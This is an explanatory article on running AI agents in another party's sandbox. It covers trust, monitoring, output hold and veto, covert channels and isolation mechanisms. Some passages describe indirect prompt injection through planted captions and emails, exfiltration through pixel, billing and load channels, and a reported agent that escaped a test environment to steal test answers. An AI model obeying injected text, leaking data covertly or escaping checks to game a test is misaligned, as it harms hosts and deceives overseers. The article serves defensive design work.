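# Sandboxed execution of delegated AI workloads: monitoring, output veto and trust between origin and host

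## Running an AI workload on another party's machine

In delegated execution, one party sends a program to run on a computer that another party controls. The sender, who wants the program's results, is the *origin*, and the party that controls the computer is the *host*. Everything the origin sends to run is the *workload*. The host usually runs it in a *sandbox*, an execution environment that limits what the program can read, change, contact and consume. Organisations have run outsiders' programs since the mainframe era. In 2026 the program is often an AI agent, and neither party can list beforehand every action it will take.

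An *AI agent* is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, picks the next action. The model receives a prompt (written instructions) and a list of tools, such as a command line or an image viewer, and outputs a request to use one of them. The surrounding software, called the *harness*, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or a limit stops it. *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model, a prompt, a set of tools and the guardrails around them.

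### A film archive and its visitor

Suppose a research group wants to find scenes of street markets in footage that a film archive has never released. The group is the origin and the archive is the host. The group sends an agent to search the footage and return a written report, 400 still images and 12 short clips. The archive allows it 8 processor cores, one GPU (the kind of chip that runs AI models quickly), two hours and 300 MB of output. That caps the job at 16 core-hours and two GPU-hours. The output limit is tight. If the stills average 300 kB, they take up 120 MB, which leaves at most 15 MB for each clip.

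The group keeps its prompts and its fine-tuned model (a general model it has trained further on its own examples) secret from the archive, so it will not hand over a model that the archive could read and copy. The group may see only the footage that the archive releases, so the archive will not send it the reels.

### What travels

The workload contains the agent's code (its tools and often its harness), its prompts and its input data, which here might be a few dozen reference photographs of markets. Many workloads also carry credentials, such as passwords and access keys, for the services the agent has to use. OpenAI advises developers to supply credentials as settings of the running environment and to keep them out of prompts, task files and generated output. This precaution makes sense because a model can repeat anything it has read.

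The origin can send either the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, or only the means to send requests to a model that runs elsewhere. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes the second arrangement. Anthropic places a session in a queue, and a worker process on the customer's own infrastructure claims it and downloads the agent's skills and stored memory. Claude, which stays on Anthropic's side, requests tool calls, and the worker runs each call locally and posts the result back. Tool inputs and outputs therefore flow to Anthropic throughout the session.

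That would defeat the purpose for the film archive, because every frame the model processed would leave the building before anyone had decided whether to release it. The group therefore has to send its weights to the archive, so the job needs a GPU and keeping the model secret becomes a problem.

### Why this differs from calling a service

When two computers cooperate over a network, usually one sends a request and the other runs its own program and replies. White (1996), in *Mobile Agent White Paper*, called this remote procedure calling and contrasted it with remote programming, in which the sender supplies the procedure as well as the data. In his example, a user wants to delete all files older than two months from a file server. With remote calls, the user's computer requests a list of the files and their ages, identifies the old ones, and sends a deletion request for each. Each request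 brings a reply, so deleting *n* files takes 2(*n* + 1) messages, or 102 messages for 50 files. A program sent to the server makes the same decisions there, so the network carries only the message that transports the program.

White thought the saving in traffic mattered less than what he called customization. If the film archive offered an ordinary search service, the group could ask only the kinds of question that the archive's programmers had foreseen. An agent can apply criteria that nobody at the archive has thought of. However, the archive then knows less about what its machine is running. With a search form, it runs code that its staff wrote and tested, whereas the group's agent is outside code, driven by a model that the archive may not inspect.

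### The life of a job

A job begins with *submission*, when the group sends the workload and a statement of what it needs. In *Airlock* (2026), a system for confining agents, the user who creates an agent provides a network policy listing the endpoints it may reach, a file-system policy listing the paths it may read or write, and the agent's credentials. OpenAI's developer kit adds a description of the files, code repositories, attached storage and output folders that the workspace will contain when the agent starts. Paths in that description cannot point outside the workspace. The group would request read access to the digitised footage, one writable output folder, and the cores, GPU, hours and megabytes already agreed, with no network connection.

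At *admission*, the archive checks who is asking, decides whether it accepts this kind of program, and grants some or all of the requested rights. Nexilume Research's *Nexus* (2026), a platform for running agents across cloud machines and personal devices, separates isolation, which limits the effects of an operation within its environment, from authorization, which determines which environment and operations a caller may use. The archive needs both, because it could still attach the wrong reels to a perfectly sealed sandbox.

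*Execution* starts when the archive launches the sandbox. The agent samples frames, passes them to its model, notes the matches and cuts the clips. Meanwhile, a *monitor*, a program outside the workload's control, checks the agent's requests against the archive's policy, and *metering* measures the resources the workload uses. If the agent tries to open a reel outside the agreed collection, the archive can refuse that one action and let the job continue. Long jobs also need an identity that outlasts any single process. Nexus represents each admitted request as a persistent task whose record links its state, outputs, failures, resource usage and charges, so the charges stay with the right job after a crash and restart.

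When the agent finishes or reaches a limit, the archive puts its output in *hold*, which means the files stay inside the archive's boundary until the archive decides whether to release them. The hold applies to all *outbound media*, meaning any content leaving the sandbox, including network messages. The film job has no network connection, so everything waits in one folder. A job with a connection could send content out in its first minute, so its host would have to hold messages during execution as well as files at the end.

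The last step is *release or refusal*. The archive's power to refuse an output at this step, or an action during execution, is its *veto*. The archive might release the report, all 12 clips and 388 of the stills, but refuse 12 stills that show a person who never agreed to appear. Without some record made before the decision, the group cannot tell whether the archive refused the 12 missing stills or the agent never produced them.

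### The mobile agents of the 1990s

*Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a publication of the US standards institute NIST, traces the practice back to the remote job entry systems of the 1960s, which let users submit programs to a central computer from terminals. Programs that could move between machines while running followed in the 1990s. Lange's *Mobile Objects and Mobile Agents* defines a mobile agent as a program that can leave the system on which it started, take its code and current state with it, and resume work on another machine. One of Lange's reasons for wanting such programs was that very large datasets should be processed where they are stored, and this still holds for the film archive.

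General Magic built the first commercial system of this kind, Telescript, for an electronic marketplace that did not yet exist. White, who described the system, imagined an agent that travels to a ticket seller's computer, buys theatre seats, goes on to a florist's computer and then returns. An agent moved by executing an instruction named "go". If the trip succeeded, its next instruction ran at the destination.

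Telescript already had much of what hosts want today. Each agent represented a person or organisation, called its authority. A group of computers under one operator refused entry to an agent unless the place it came from could prove that authority. Permits capped an agent's lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and its amount of computation, and the system destroyed an agent that tried to exceed them. The agent's own authority, the place it visited and the operator of the surrounding computers could each issue a permit, and the agent could do only what all three allowed. White's sample shopping agent limited itself to 90 per cent of its time and computation so that it could still return if the errand took too long. The film archive's visitor also needs to reserve time, because an agent that searches until the last minute of its two hours has none left to write the report.

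IBM's Tokyo laboratory followed with Aglets, mobile agents written in Java. In *A Security Model for Aglets*, Karjoth, Lange and Oshima (1997) resolved conflicts over limits in the host's favour. If the owner allowed an agent ten seconds on each machine and the host allowed five, the agent got five. They also noted that a dishonest host could plant its own tasks in a visiting agent and leave the owner to pay for them. Of the security problems they listed, researchers had found serious solutions for protecting the host from agents and agents from each other, but none for protecting an agent from its host. An agent could not verify that the host would run it correctly, run it to completion or send it on as requested.

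A host can restrict a program because the program reaches files and networks only through the host's system, but the program has no similar control over the host. Jansen and Karygiannis observed that the host can watch every instruction an agent executes and read all the unencrypted data it brings. They wrote that signatures expose changes to the agent's code, but that nobody had a general way to detect malicious changes to its state or to the data it produced on the host.

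Mobile agents never became common. Lange blamed Telescript's short life on its proprietary language and network, and ordinary client-server programs could do most of the individual jobs about as well. *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research* (Kotz, Gray and Rus, 2002) urged the field to turn from roaming agents to mobile code in all its forms. The security problem remains for AI workloads, but the available protections have changed. Karjoth and his colleagues were pessimistic about preventing tampering except with trusted hardware in the host's machine, and such hardware is now on sale. Airlock uses it to hide a workload's input and output from the host while still confining the agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) likewise calls for a system in which nobody can inspect or alter the agent's computation, even on a compromised cloud, and enforceable rules govern everything the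 agent does to the outside world.

The other change works against the host. A Telescript agent followed a procedure written by a programmer, and a patient enough host could have read it. The group's agent decides what to do next by running a model, and the archive could not predict from the model's weights which reels the agent will open, even if the group let it read them.

### Where delegated agents run in 2026

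The simplest current example is the hosted sandbox service, where a developer rents a confined computer for an agent. The software company Docker runs customers' coding agents on its own infrastructure. According to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026), each agent runs in a micro virtual machine, a small simulated computer that the hardware isolates from its neighbours. OpenAI sells sandboxes in three sizes, from one virtual processor with 1 GB of memory to four with 16 GB. Outbound network access is open by default, but the customer can restrict it or switch it off. These hosts sell confinement and own none of the data that the agent works on, so they have much less reason than a film archive to examine the output.

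Cloud agent platforms also supply the harness, and the roles of origin and host can be divided in unexpected ways. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), published in September, describes a service in which OpenAI manages the harness and the customer chooses where the sandbox runs. Anthropic first ran its whole service itself, then let customers run the sandbox. On 12 November it opened a private beta, announced in *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), in which the customer runs the harness too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Private Beta for Company-Run Claude Agent Infrastructure* (2026) reported that the customer keeps session history in its own database and credentials in its own secrets manager, and that the sandbox contains neither. Requests to the model still go to Anthropic, to another cloud provider or to a gateway inside the company. A customer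 that runs all this for its own staff is both origin and host, and the party it has to rely on is whoever runs the model.

Secure data environments come closest to the film archive. GRAIMATTER, a British project on releasing AI models from these environments, describes a trusted research environment as a highly secure computing environment that gives approved researchers access to data. Staff hold each outgoing file while they check it for anything that could identify a person, then release it or refuse to. Because this checking is slow, SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) set out principles for automating part of it.

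These environments mostly expect researchers to bring questions and ordinary analysis code. UK LLC, which holds linked data from British population studies, forbids researchers from bringing in pre-trained models or weights under any circumstances, and from taking any AI model out. Under those rules, it would refuse the research group's agent before considering its sandbox or output. UK LLC describes the policy as cautious and expects to broaden what it lets in. DARE UK, a national programme for such environments, tested AI models on research tasks and hopes that the environments will offer local models of their own. A group that used the host's model would have no weights to hide, but it would lose the fine-tuning that made its agent worth sending.

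## What each side can lose and what it needs from the other

The film archive could lose control of its machines and of footage it has never released. The research group could lose its model and prompts, pay for work the archive never did, or build its research on a report that somebody altered. Each side can prevent some of these losses, but for the others it can at best make sure that it finds out or that someone is held liable.

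### Trust, guarantee and accountability

A *guarantee* is a property that holds as long as stated assumptions hold. If the archive's operating system limits the output folder to 300 MB, the agent cannot deliver more than that unless a flaw in the system lets it get around the limit. The archive can rely on this whatever it thinks of the group. *Trust* is reliance without such a guarantee. If the group puts its weights on the archive's ordinary disks, it trusts the archive not to copy them. A technician could copy them in minutes, and the group would probably never know.

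*Accountability* leaves the forbidden act possible but attaches a consequence to it. Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011), in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, call an entity accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever it violates the policy, there is some chance above zero that it is, or could be, punished. The punishment must leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. An entity can be accountable in this sense and still expect to gain from a violation. Suppose the model is worth $5,000 to the archive, the contract sets a $50,000 penalty for copying it, and the group would discover one copy in a hundred. The archive is accountable, because a discovered copy costs it a net $45,000. But the expected penalty is only $500, so the archive would still gain $4,500 on average by copying.

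Other researchers put more weight on identifying who is at fault. In *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes define a protocol as accountable if it can identify every party whose deviation from it caused a security violation. In *A Case for the Accountable Cloud*, Haeberlen (2009) wanted cloud computing to produce evidence that a judge could check, because the provider does not know what the customer's program should do and the customer sees the machines only from a distance, so each tends to suspect the other when something fails. In the film job, likewise, if the agent's report misses half the markets, the group will suspect the archive's machine and the archive will suspect the agent.

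Feigenbaum and colleagues point out that punishment can work without identifying the offender. For example, an auction's rules can leave a dishonest bidder worse off even if nobody notices the dishonesty. The group and the archive already know each other's names, so their difficulty is proving misconduct.

### Ten needs

The table gives the strongest protection available for each need. "Enforced" means the breach cannot happen while the condition in the last column holds. "Detected" means the injured side can find out afterwards, and "compensated" means a payment or penalty is the only remedy. A trusted execution environment (TEE), which appears in two entries, is a hardware-protected area whose memory the machine's administrator cannot read or alter.

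| Need | A breach in the film job | Strongest protection | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host: containment | The agent opens reels outside the agreed collection | Enforced | The sandbox has no flaw the agent can exploit |
| Host: bounded use | The agent runs past its two hours | Enforced | The agent cannot change the limits |
| Host: no forbidden content leaves | A still shows a person who never agreed to appear | Enforced for what reviewers recognise, compensated for the rest | Every output goes through the hold |
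| Host: no leak of its own data | Unreleased footage leaves inside permitted files | Enforced only as a cap on the amount, compensated for the rest | The agent has no other way out |
| Host: someone answerable | The group denies that it sent the agent | Identity enforced, damage compensated | The group signed the workload and can pay |
| Origin: secrecy of code and data | A technician copies the weights | Enforced with a TEE, otherwise compensated if the group ever finds out | The hardware works as its maker describes |
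| Origin: faithful execution | The archive skips most of the frames | Enforced with a TEE, otherwise sometimes detected | As above, or the group can repeat part of the work |
| Origin: honest bill | The archive charges for three GPU-hours instead of two | Detected | The archive does not control the measurement |
| Origin: delivery | The archive switches the machine off | Compensated | The group can prove what the archive owed it |
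| Origin: refusals it can tell from tampering | Twelve stills are missing without explanation | Detected | A trustworthy list of outputs existed before the decision |

Blocking forbidden content and preventing data leaks are separate needs because a reviewer who catches the first can miss the second. A face in a still is visible, but an agent could also hide unreleased footage in tiny changes to the still's pixels. This would be a *covert channel*, a way to pass information through something not meant to carry it.

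The group can check only half of the work. It can see whether each still image shows a street market, but it cannot count the markets the agent missed because it is not allowed to watch the footage. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats ease of verification as a basic property of any delegated task. If the result is easy to verify, the delegator does not need to trust the delegate. Otherwise, it needs either a delegate it trusts or expensive oversight.

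*AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019) starts from three of the origin's worries: losing control of its code and data, not knowing whether the host's environment is intact, and having no measurement of resource use that both sides trust. Its *two-way sandbox* protects the host and the workload from each other. No such design can guarantee delivery, because the host can always shut the workload down. *Airlock* and *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* both exclude denial of service, where a host stops or delays the work, from their guarantees.

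### What researchers thought possible in the 1990s

In *Security for Mobile Agents* (1996), Farmer, Guttman and Swarup asked which security goals remain achievable when the participants are competitors who may cheat. They imagined a travel agency's agent that compares fares on the servers of two airlines. The second airline could raise the first one's fares in the agent's memory. The first could change the agent's request to the second airline from two seats to 100, so that the second airline's flight looks full and later customers have to turn to the first.

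They found no way to ensure that a host would run an agent correctly and to completion, and Karjoth and his colleagues reached the same conclusion a year later. The sender also could not verify the host's software or keep the agent's code and data private. It normally could not check afterwards whether the host had run the agent faithfully, because a sender who knew the right result would not have needed to send the agent. They considered it easy to verify who wrote and sent an agent, detect changes to its code, encrypt it in transit and decide what it may access. Most of the goals they considered impossible are needs of the origin, while the easy ones mostly serve the host.

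A footnote made an exception for senders with some assurance about the host's hardware and operating system. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are designed to provide part of that assurance, so the table's entries on secrecy and execution are more optimistic.

Jansen and Karygiannis sorted threats into four categories by attacker and target. NIST withdrew their publication in 2018, noting in its catalogue entry that technologies had become "significantly more complex". The categories still fit most attacks, but an AI agent changes something in each.

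| Attacker and target | Threats in the 1999 list | What an AI agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent attacks host | False identity, overload, unauthorised access | A model can look for flaws that its origin never knew about |
| Agent attacks agent | False identity, overload, unauthorised access, denying past transactions | Agents can mislead each other in ordinary sentences |
| Host attacks agent | False identity, denial of service, eavesdropping, alteration | A host can copy a trained model or run a cheaper one in its place |
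| Outsider attacks host | False identity, unauthorised access, overload, copying and replaying messages | An outsider can steer an agent with text, without touching the host's system |

An older safeguard, the group's signature on its code, also loses much of its value. It still proves that nobody has altered the agent, but even an unaltered agent's behaviour "is generated, not known in advance", according to *Sandlock* (2026), a system for confining agent code.

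The other safeguard is a check on the agent's stored state. Farmer and colleagues described an agent that collects security data from another computer and brings it back to its home computer. If a hostile host swaps the two stored addresses, the agent collects data from its home computer and brings it to the attacker. They proposed that each agent carry a function that tests whether its state is safe before a host runs it. That can work when the state consists of addresses and numbers, but an AI agent's state includes everything it has read during the job, so a comparable test would have to judge the meaning of every sentence.

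### An honest origin with a misled agent

Suppose somebody adds a caption to one of the archive's reels that tells AI systems to leave certain market scenes out of their reports. The agent reads captions as part of its job, and a model does not reliably separate text it should examine from instructions it should follow. An attack through material that the agent processes is called an *indirect prompt injection*.

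*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families. An attack normally had to make the agent do something harmful and not mention it in its final answer. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could read the earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for, so the organisers regard these rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. But an attacker who planted 200 captions, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of working, would succeed at least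 once about 63 per cent of the time.

The archive's technical controls do not depend on the agent being trustworthy. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that runs agents in small virtual machines, assumes that the agent is hostile, perhaps because of a file it has read, and trusts the host completely. The group is worse off, because it could still receive a false report even if the archive ran the agent exactly as sent, billed honestly and delivered every file. Faithful execution means only that the host ran what it received. *Airlock* likewise excludes the correctness of an agent's answers from its guarantees.

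An agent can also do harm when nobody has planted anything. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, July 2026) reports that an agent running on OpenAI's models left a test environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and data, to get the answers to its test.

### Why trust in an origin does not cover its workload

The case for confining even a respected origin's agent runs as follows:

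1. Trust in an origin is a judgement about its intentions and competence, based on its past conduct.
2. On the host's machine it is the workload that acts, while the origin is elsewhere.
3. What the workload does depends on its model and on what it reads during the job. The origin cannot list these actions beforehand and does not control everything the workload reads.
4. A well-meaning and competent origin can therefore send a workload that harms its host.
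5. So trust in the origin is not a sufficient reason to leave its workload unconfined.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about what the workload reads. That claim is much weaker for a conventional program, because its author wrote out each step, although bugs still make it partly true.

A host might answer that reputation and contracts already deal with this. A respected origin tests its agents because an incident would drive customers away, and a contract can make it pay for damage. Cloud computing has worked this way for years in the other direction. Goltzsche and colleagues observe that customers rely on the reputations of well-known providers. On this view, the origin's trustworthiness is good evidence about its agent, and strict confinement adds cost for little benefit.

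Reputation probably makes incidents rarer, and a contract makes payment more likely. Haeberlen still argued for treating even Amazon, Microsoft and Google as possibly faulty. Such companies are unlikely to cheat, but an intruder, a software bug or a disgruntled employee can have the same effects as cheating. The same is true of a respected origin, where an agent that misreads its task can also have those effects.

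The remaining risk matters more when the host can't undo the damage. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on tasks with irreversible effects. The group can reimburse the archive for an extra GPU-hour, but nobody can recall a film once copies are circulating. The archive could sensibly give origins with a good reputation more hours or easier payment terms, while keeping the sandbox and the hold for everyone.

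### A hostile origin

Suppose the group wants the unreleased footage and has built its agent to smuggle it out. The agent can do this without breaking the sandbox, because it already has permission to read the footage and to write 300 MB of output. If it hid data in 1 per cent of that output, it could take 3 MB, or about ten extra stills at 300 kB each. The archive is therefore least protected against leaks of its own data, even when its sandbox works perfectly.

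The group could also lie about the archive. Haeberlen warned that criminals might extort money from a provider by threatening its reputation, and that competitors might try to frame it with a flood of complaints. An audit should therefore eventually report every violation, never report one that did not happen, and produce evidence that an outsider who trusts neither side can check. Haeberlen would accept an audit that catches violations only with high probability, but not one that sometimes blames the innocent. If someone is to be answerable for a fault, the archive needs to be able to prove when the fault was not its own.

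### A hostile host

Commercial AI services show what a dishonest host could do, because their customers also pay for computation that they cannot watch. Many charge by the token, a short piece of text, and bill for reasoning that the customer never sees. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked three methods for auditing such bills. Under one method, the provider submits its hidden reasoning in blocks, and an auditor samples some and checks whether they fit the answer. A provider can pad the submission with copies of genuine blocks, which also pass the check. This inflated the count by 1,469 per cent on average, which would turn a $100 bill into about $1,569. Even when the customer could read all the reasoning, a provider could overstate the count by about 51 per cent without detection, partly because the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways.

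These experiments show why the table requires a measurement that the archive does not control. If the archive supplies all the evidence, an auditor can establish only that the archive's records agree with each other. The experiments do not show that any provider cheats.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about faithful execution. It studied resellers that claim to offer access to well-known models, found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers, and tested 24 access points belonging to three of them. Eleven of these access points failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Chance is unlikely to explain a 47-point gap, but identity tests of this kind are probabilistic, and the other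 14 services may behave differently.

Individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time of writing. A customer who detected the substitution could still have nobody to claim against, so the origin, like the host, needs someone it can hold responsible.

### Both against a third party

The group and the archive could also collude. Suppose the archive has promised the people in its films that it will release nothing without their consent, but now wants to sell the footage secretly. It could use the group's search as a cover. The archive's machines would stay safe and the group would get its results and an accurate bill, but the people in the films would lose the protection they were promised. A hold and a veto protect outsiders only if the host wants to use them, and a record signed by both sides does not protect outsiders if both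 sides lie.

*Airlock* considers a narrower version, in which the agent and the host's system work together against the user who set the rules. It puts the monitor and its log in a protected virtual machine that neither the agent nor the host's system controls, and it can anchor the log in an outside ledger so that later changes to the log can be detected. The agent could still pass information to the host through the values or timing of its requests to simulated devices.

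An outsider may not know whom to blame. According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Hugging Face reported the July break-in to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Nobody had colluded in that case, but Hugging Face, like any third party, could see the damage while someone else held the records that explained it.

### Where the needs conflict

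The more the archive knows about the agent, the better it can check the outgoing files. With the prompts and the model, its staff could look for instructions to hide footage and compare the stills with what an honest agent would produce. But the group wants to keep the prompts and the model secret, and its report may also contain unpublished findings. Hoque and colleagues describe the same deadlock with the roles reversed, where providers hide their models for good commercial reasons and so withhold what an auditor would need. The archive can either inspect only the finished files and accept the risk of hidden footage, or insist on seeing more and perhaps lose the visitor. A checking program inside a TEE could read the material without showing it to the archive's staff, but both sides would then have to rely on that program.

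The archive's veto conflicts with the group's claim to delivery, because the group cannot have a right to a file that the archive may refuse. A review deadline does not help much. If the system releases files automatically after 48 hours, a slow review causes a leak, and if it deletes them instead, the group loses its work.

The group can still ask for an honest account of what the archive refused. An *output manifest* is a signed list of hashes of everything the workload produced, made before the host decides what to release. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file does. If the manifest lists 400 stills and the group receives 388, the group knows that 12 more existed and can check that nobody altered the ones it has. This works only if the archive cannot edit the list first. The group also cannot learn the archive's reasons from the hashes, so the archive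 could refuse the 12 best stills and sell them itself. To limit that, the contract would have to state the permitted grounds for refusal and let someone other than the archive inspect the refused files.

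## How a sandbox limits what the workload can reach

Before the job starts, the archive can choose which reels, folders, devices and network addresses the agent can reach, so it does not have to rely only on a decision about the finished files. The agent cannot leak a reel it cannot open, even if it is misled or hostile.

### Isolation and confinement

*Isolation* keeps a program apart from the other programs and data on a machine, so that a fault or an attack is less likely to spread. A former consultant writes in *Sandboxing and Workload Isolation*, an article from the cloud company Fly.io, that the most common isolation mechanism at technology companies was "nothing". Most of these companies ran only their own software and had little to separate, unlike a host that runs strangers' agents.

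A program is *confined* if it cannot pass what it learns to anyone except the party that called it. If the group's agent copied a frame to a public website, it would not be confined, even if it damaged nothing on the archive's machine and the isolation between programs was perfect. Isolation is still the main means of confining a program, as Shmatikov teaches in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, because a program that can reach less has fewer ways to send anything out.

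### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could use somebody else's program without letting it send the customer's data to the program's owner. In the film job, the archive is the customer, the agent is the program and the group is the owner. Lampson observed that a program that does its work badly leaves wrong results as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

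"A Note on the Confinement Problem" lists seven ways a program could leak a user's data to the program's owner. The program could remember the data until its owner next called it, write the data to the owner's folder, give the owner access to a temporary file, or send a message. It could encode the data in its bill. It could open and close a file in an agreed pattern while a second program repeatedly checked whether it was open. It could also vary its use of the processor and disk while a second program measured how much the machine slowed down.

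Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds:

- *Storage channels* use anything the system stores that the program can change and an unconfined program can read, including whether a file is open.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the program is supposed to have, such as the bill.
- *Covert channels* use things never intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine.

Later usage is looser, and most writers now count storage channels as covert too.

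A program can leak information even through its bill. Suppose the archive charges for GPU time by the second. The two-hour limit allows 7,201 different totals, from 0 to 7,200 seconds, so an agent that can choose its total can send log₂(7,201), or about 12.8 bits. That is enough to tell the group which of 7,000 unreleased reels shows a particular person. If the archive rounds to the nearest quarter of an hour, only nine totals remain, which can carry about 3.2 bits. Lampson expected restrictions on the form of a bill to reduce the leak in this way, but saw that removing the last few bits would take much more drastic measures.

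*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so ordinary bug fixes do not remove them. For example, sharing a processor fairly between two programs causes one to slow down when the other is busy.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, under which the confined program never calls any other program. That would be sufficient but impractical, since even reading a file involves a call to the operating system. He therefore proposed a weaker rule, transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must either be trusted not to leak or be confined as well.

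Lampson proposed that the customer determine everything the program puts into two channels that could leak data, the bill and the machine's load. The customer could compute the bill from the owner's published prices, much as companies do with purchase orders. The operating system could hide changes in load by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. Because this can use a lot of the machine's capacity, Lampson suggested that a customer who can tolerate some leakage could just limit its rate.

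The film job is harder than Lampson's problem in one respect, because the research group both owns the agent and receives its results. In Lampson's version, the customer receives the results and the program's owner receives only the bill. To control everything that reaches the research group, the archive would have to write the report itself. A sandbox can close the other routes out, but the output folder has to stay open. The agent could also signal by varying the machine's load, which the archive can deal with more easily. Nobody can pick up that signal if no other outsider's program runs on the machine during the job and nobody outside can measure the machine's speed.

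### Three conditions on a monitor

A sandbox needs a monitor to enforce the limits on what a program may reach. Since the early 1970s, security engineers have required such a monitor to check every access, to be impossible for the program to alter, and to be small enough for people to verify.

If the archive's monitor checks requests to open files but a video library can read the disk directly, the agent can open any reel through the library. If the monitor runs under the same user account as the agent, the agent may be able to switch it off. The size condition applies to the *trusted computing base*, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. A thousand-line monitor is easy to read, but if it depends on an operating system with tens of millions of lines, a flaw in any of those lines could defeat it.

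### Mechanisms in order of strength

A program reaches files, networks and devices by making *system calls*, which are requests to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. The main sandboxing mechanisms differ in how much of the host's kernel the workload can reach.

The lightest sandboxes filter the system calls a program makes to the kernel. On Linux, seccomp blocks chosen system calls, and Landlock limits the file paths a program can use. The archive could block all network calls, let the agent read only the agreed reels and let it write only to the output folder. The agent would still share the host's kernel, and each permitted call would run that kernel's code, so a flaw in the code behind one permitted call could be enough for an escape.

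A *container* gives a set of programs its own view of the file system, network and running programs. It looks like a separate computer to the agent, but the agent's system calls still go to the host's kernel. *Airlock* cites cases of agents escaping containers through configuration mistakes and software bugs.

*gVisor*, a sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the workload and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself. It needs the host's kernel for some operations, so the workload and the host still share that kernel, but the workload can no longer call most of it directly. AWS Labs offers a design for Amazon's cloud that uses gVisor to run scripts from users and commands written by models. Researchers have found flaws in the part of gVisor that handles networking.

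*WebAssembly*, an instruction format first common in web browsers, removes direct system calls. A program can use only its own block of memory and the functions that the host supplies. The archive could supply one function to return the next frame and another to save a still. The program still shares the kernel and the runtime that executes it with the host. WebAssembly's place in the order is debatable because a host that supplies powerful functions loses much of the protection.

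A *micro virtual machine*, or microVM, such as the ones Docker uses to run coding agents, has its own kernel. The processor's virtualisation features keep its memory separate, and a program called a *hypervisor* manages the separation. An agent that takes over the kernel inside controls only the simulated computer, and still has to break the hypervisor or a simulated device to reach the host. Firecracker, open-source software for running microVMs, simulates only five devices to leave fewer places to attack. The workload still shares the physical processor and memory with the host, and relies on the host's kernel to help run the virtual machine.

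In November 2026 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, extended this approach with Nitro Sandboxes, which give individual containers and other workloads their own microVMs. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that each sandbox runs beside the customer's rented virtual machine, not inside it. The customer's machine supplies the processor time and memory, but AWS's Nitro hypervisor enforces the boundary. The hypervisor, which AWS describes as deliberately minimised, divides up the processor and memory, while separate computers in the same enclosure handle networking and storage.

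The next table lists what each mechanism relies on and what it costs.

| Mechanism | Trusted computing base | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| System call filters and file rules | The host's whole kernel and the hardware | Very little memory or start-up time, but somebody has to write rules that fit the program |
| Container | The same, plus the software that sets up containers | Little beyond storage for the container's files |
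| gVisor | gVisor, the host's kernel and the hardware | Extra work on each system call, which slows programs that open many files |
| WebAssembly | The compiler, the runtime, the supplied functions, the host's kernel and the hardware | Developers must compile each program for it, and many existing tools will not run |
| Firecracker microVM | Firecracker, the host's kernel and the hardware | Under 5 MiB of extra memory and 125 ms to start, according to Firecracker's developers |
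| Nitro Sandbox | The Nitro hypervisor, AWS's supporting devices and the hardware | No extra charge and near-native speed, according to AWS, but with limits on size and equipment |

Overhead is no longer a strong reason to avoid giving each workload a separate kernel. By Firecracker's figures, 1,000 microVMs add less than 5,000 MiB (about 5 GB) of memory overhead, and a host could create them in about seven seconds at the top rate of 150 a second. Cloud companies already combine virtual machines with containers. The Stack reports that Microsoft's Azure uses Kata, which runs containers in lightweight virtual machines, so that customers can mix trusted and untrusted workloads on one cluster. Google's Agent Sandbox can use either Kata or gVisor.

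According to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026), customers can run at most five Nitro Sandboxes per virtual processor, and on processors that run two threads per core, customers get half the compute. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that different customers' machines never share a core's threads or its fastest memory caches, because programs that share them can leak information to each other. The halved compute is probably meant to prevent the same leaks. If so, AWS is giving up compute to block a covert channel, as Lampson expected someone would have to.

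Nitro Sandboxes also cannot give a workload direct access to a GPU, so the film agent could not run inside one. The archive could put the agent's tools in the sandbox and the model on a separate GPU machine, but then the agent would need a network connection.

### Network access and credentials

The safest default is to refuse every network connection. The host then adds an *allowlist*, which names the few approved destinations that the workload may contact. Listing forbidden destinations instead fails as soon as the agent finds an address that nobody thought to list. AWS Labs suggests allowlists for finance, healthcare and government. The film agent's list might contain the GPU machine and the archive's catalogue.

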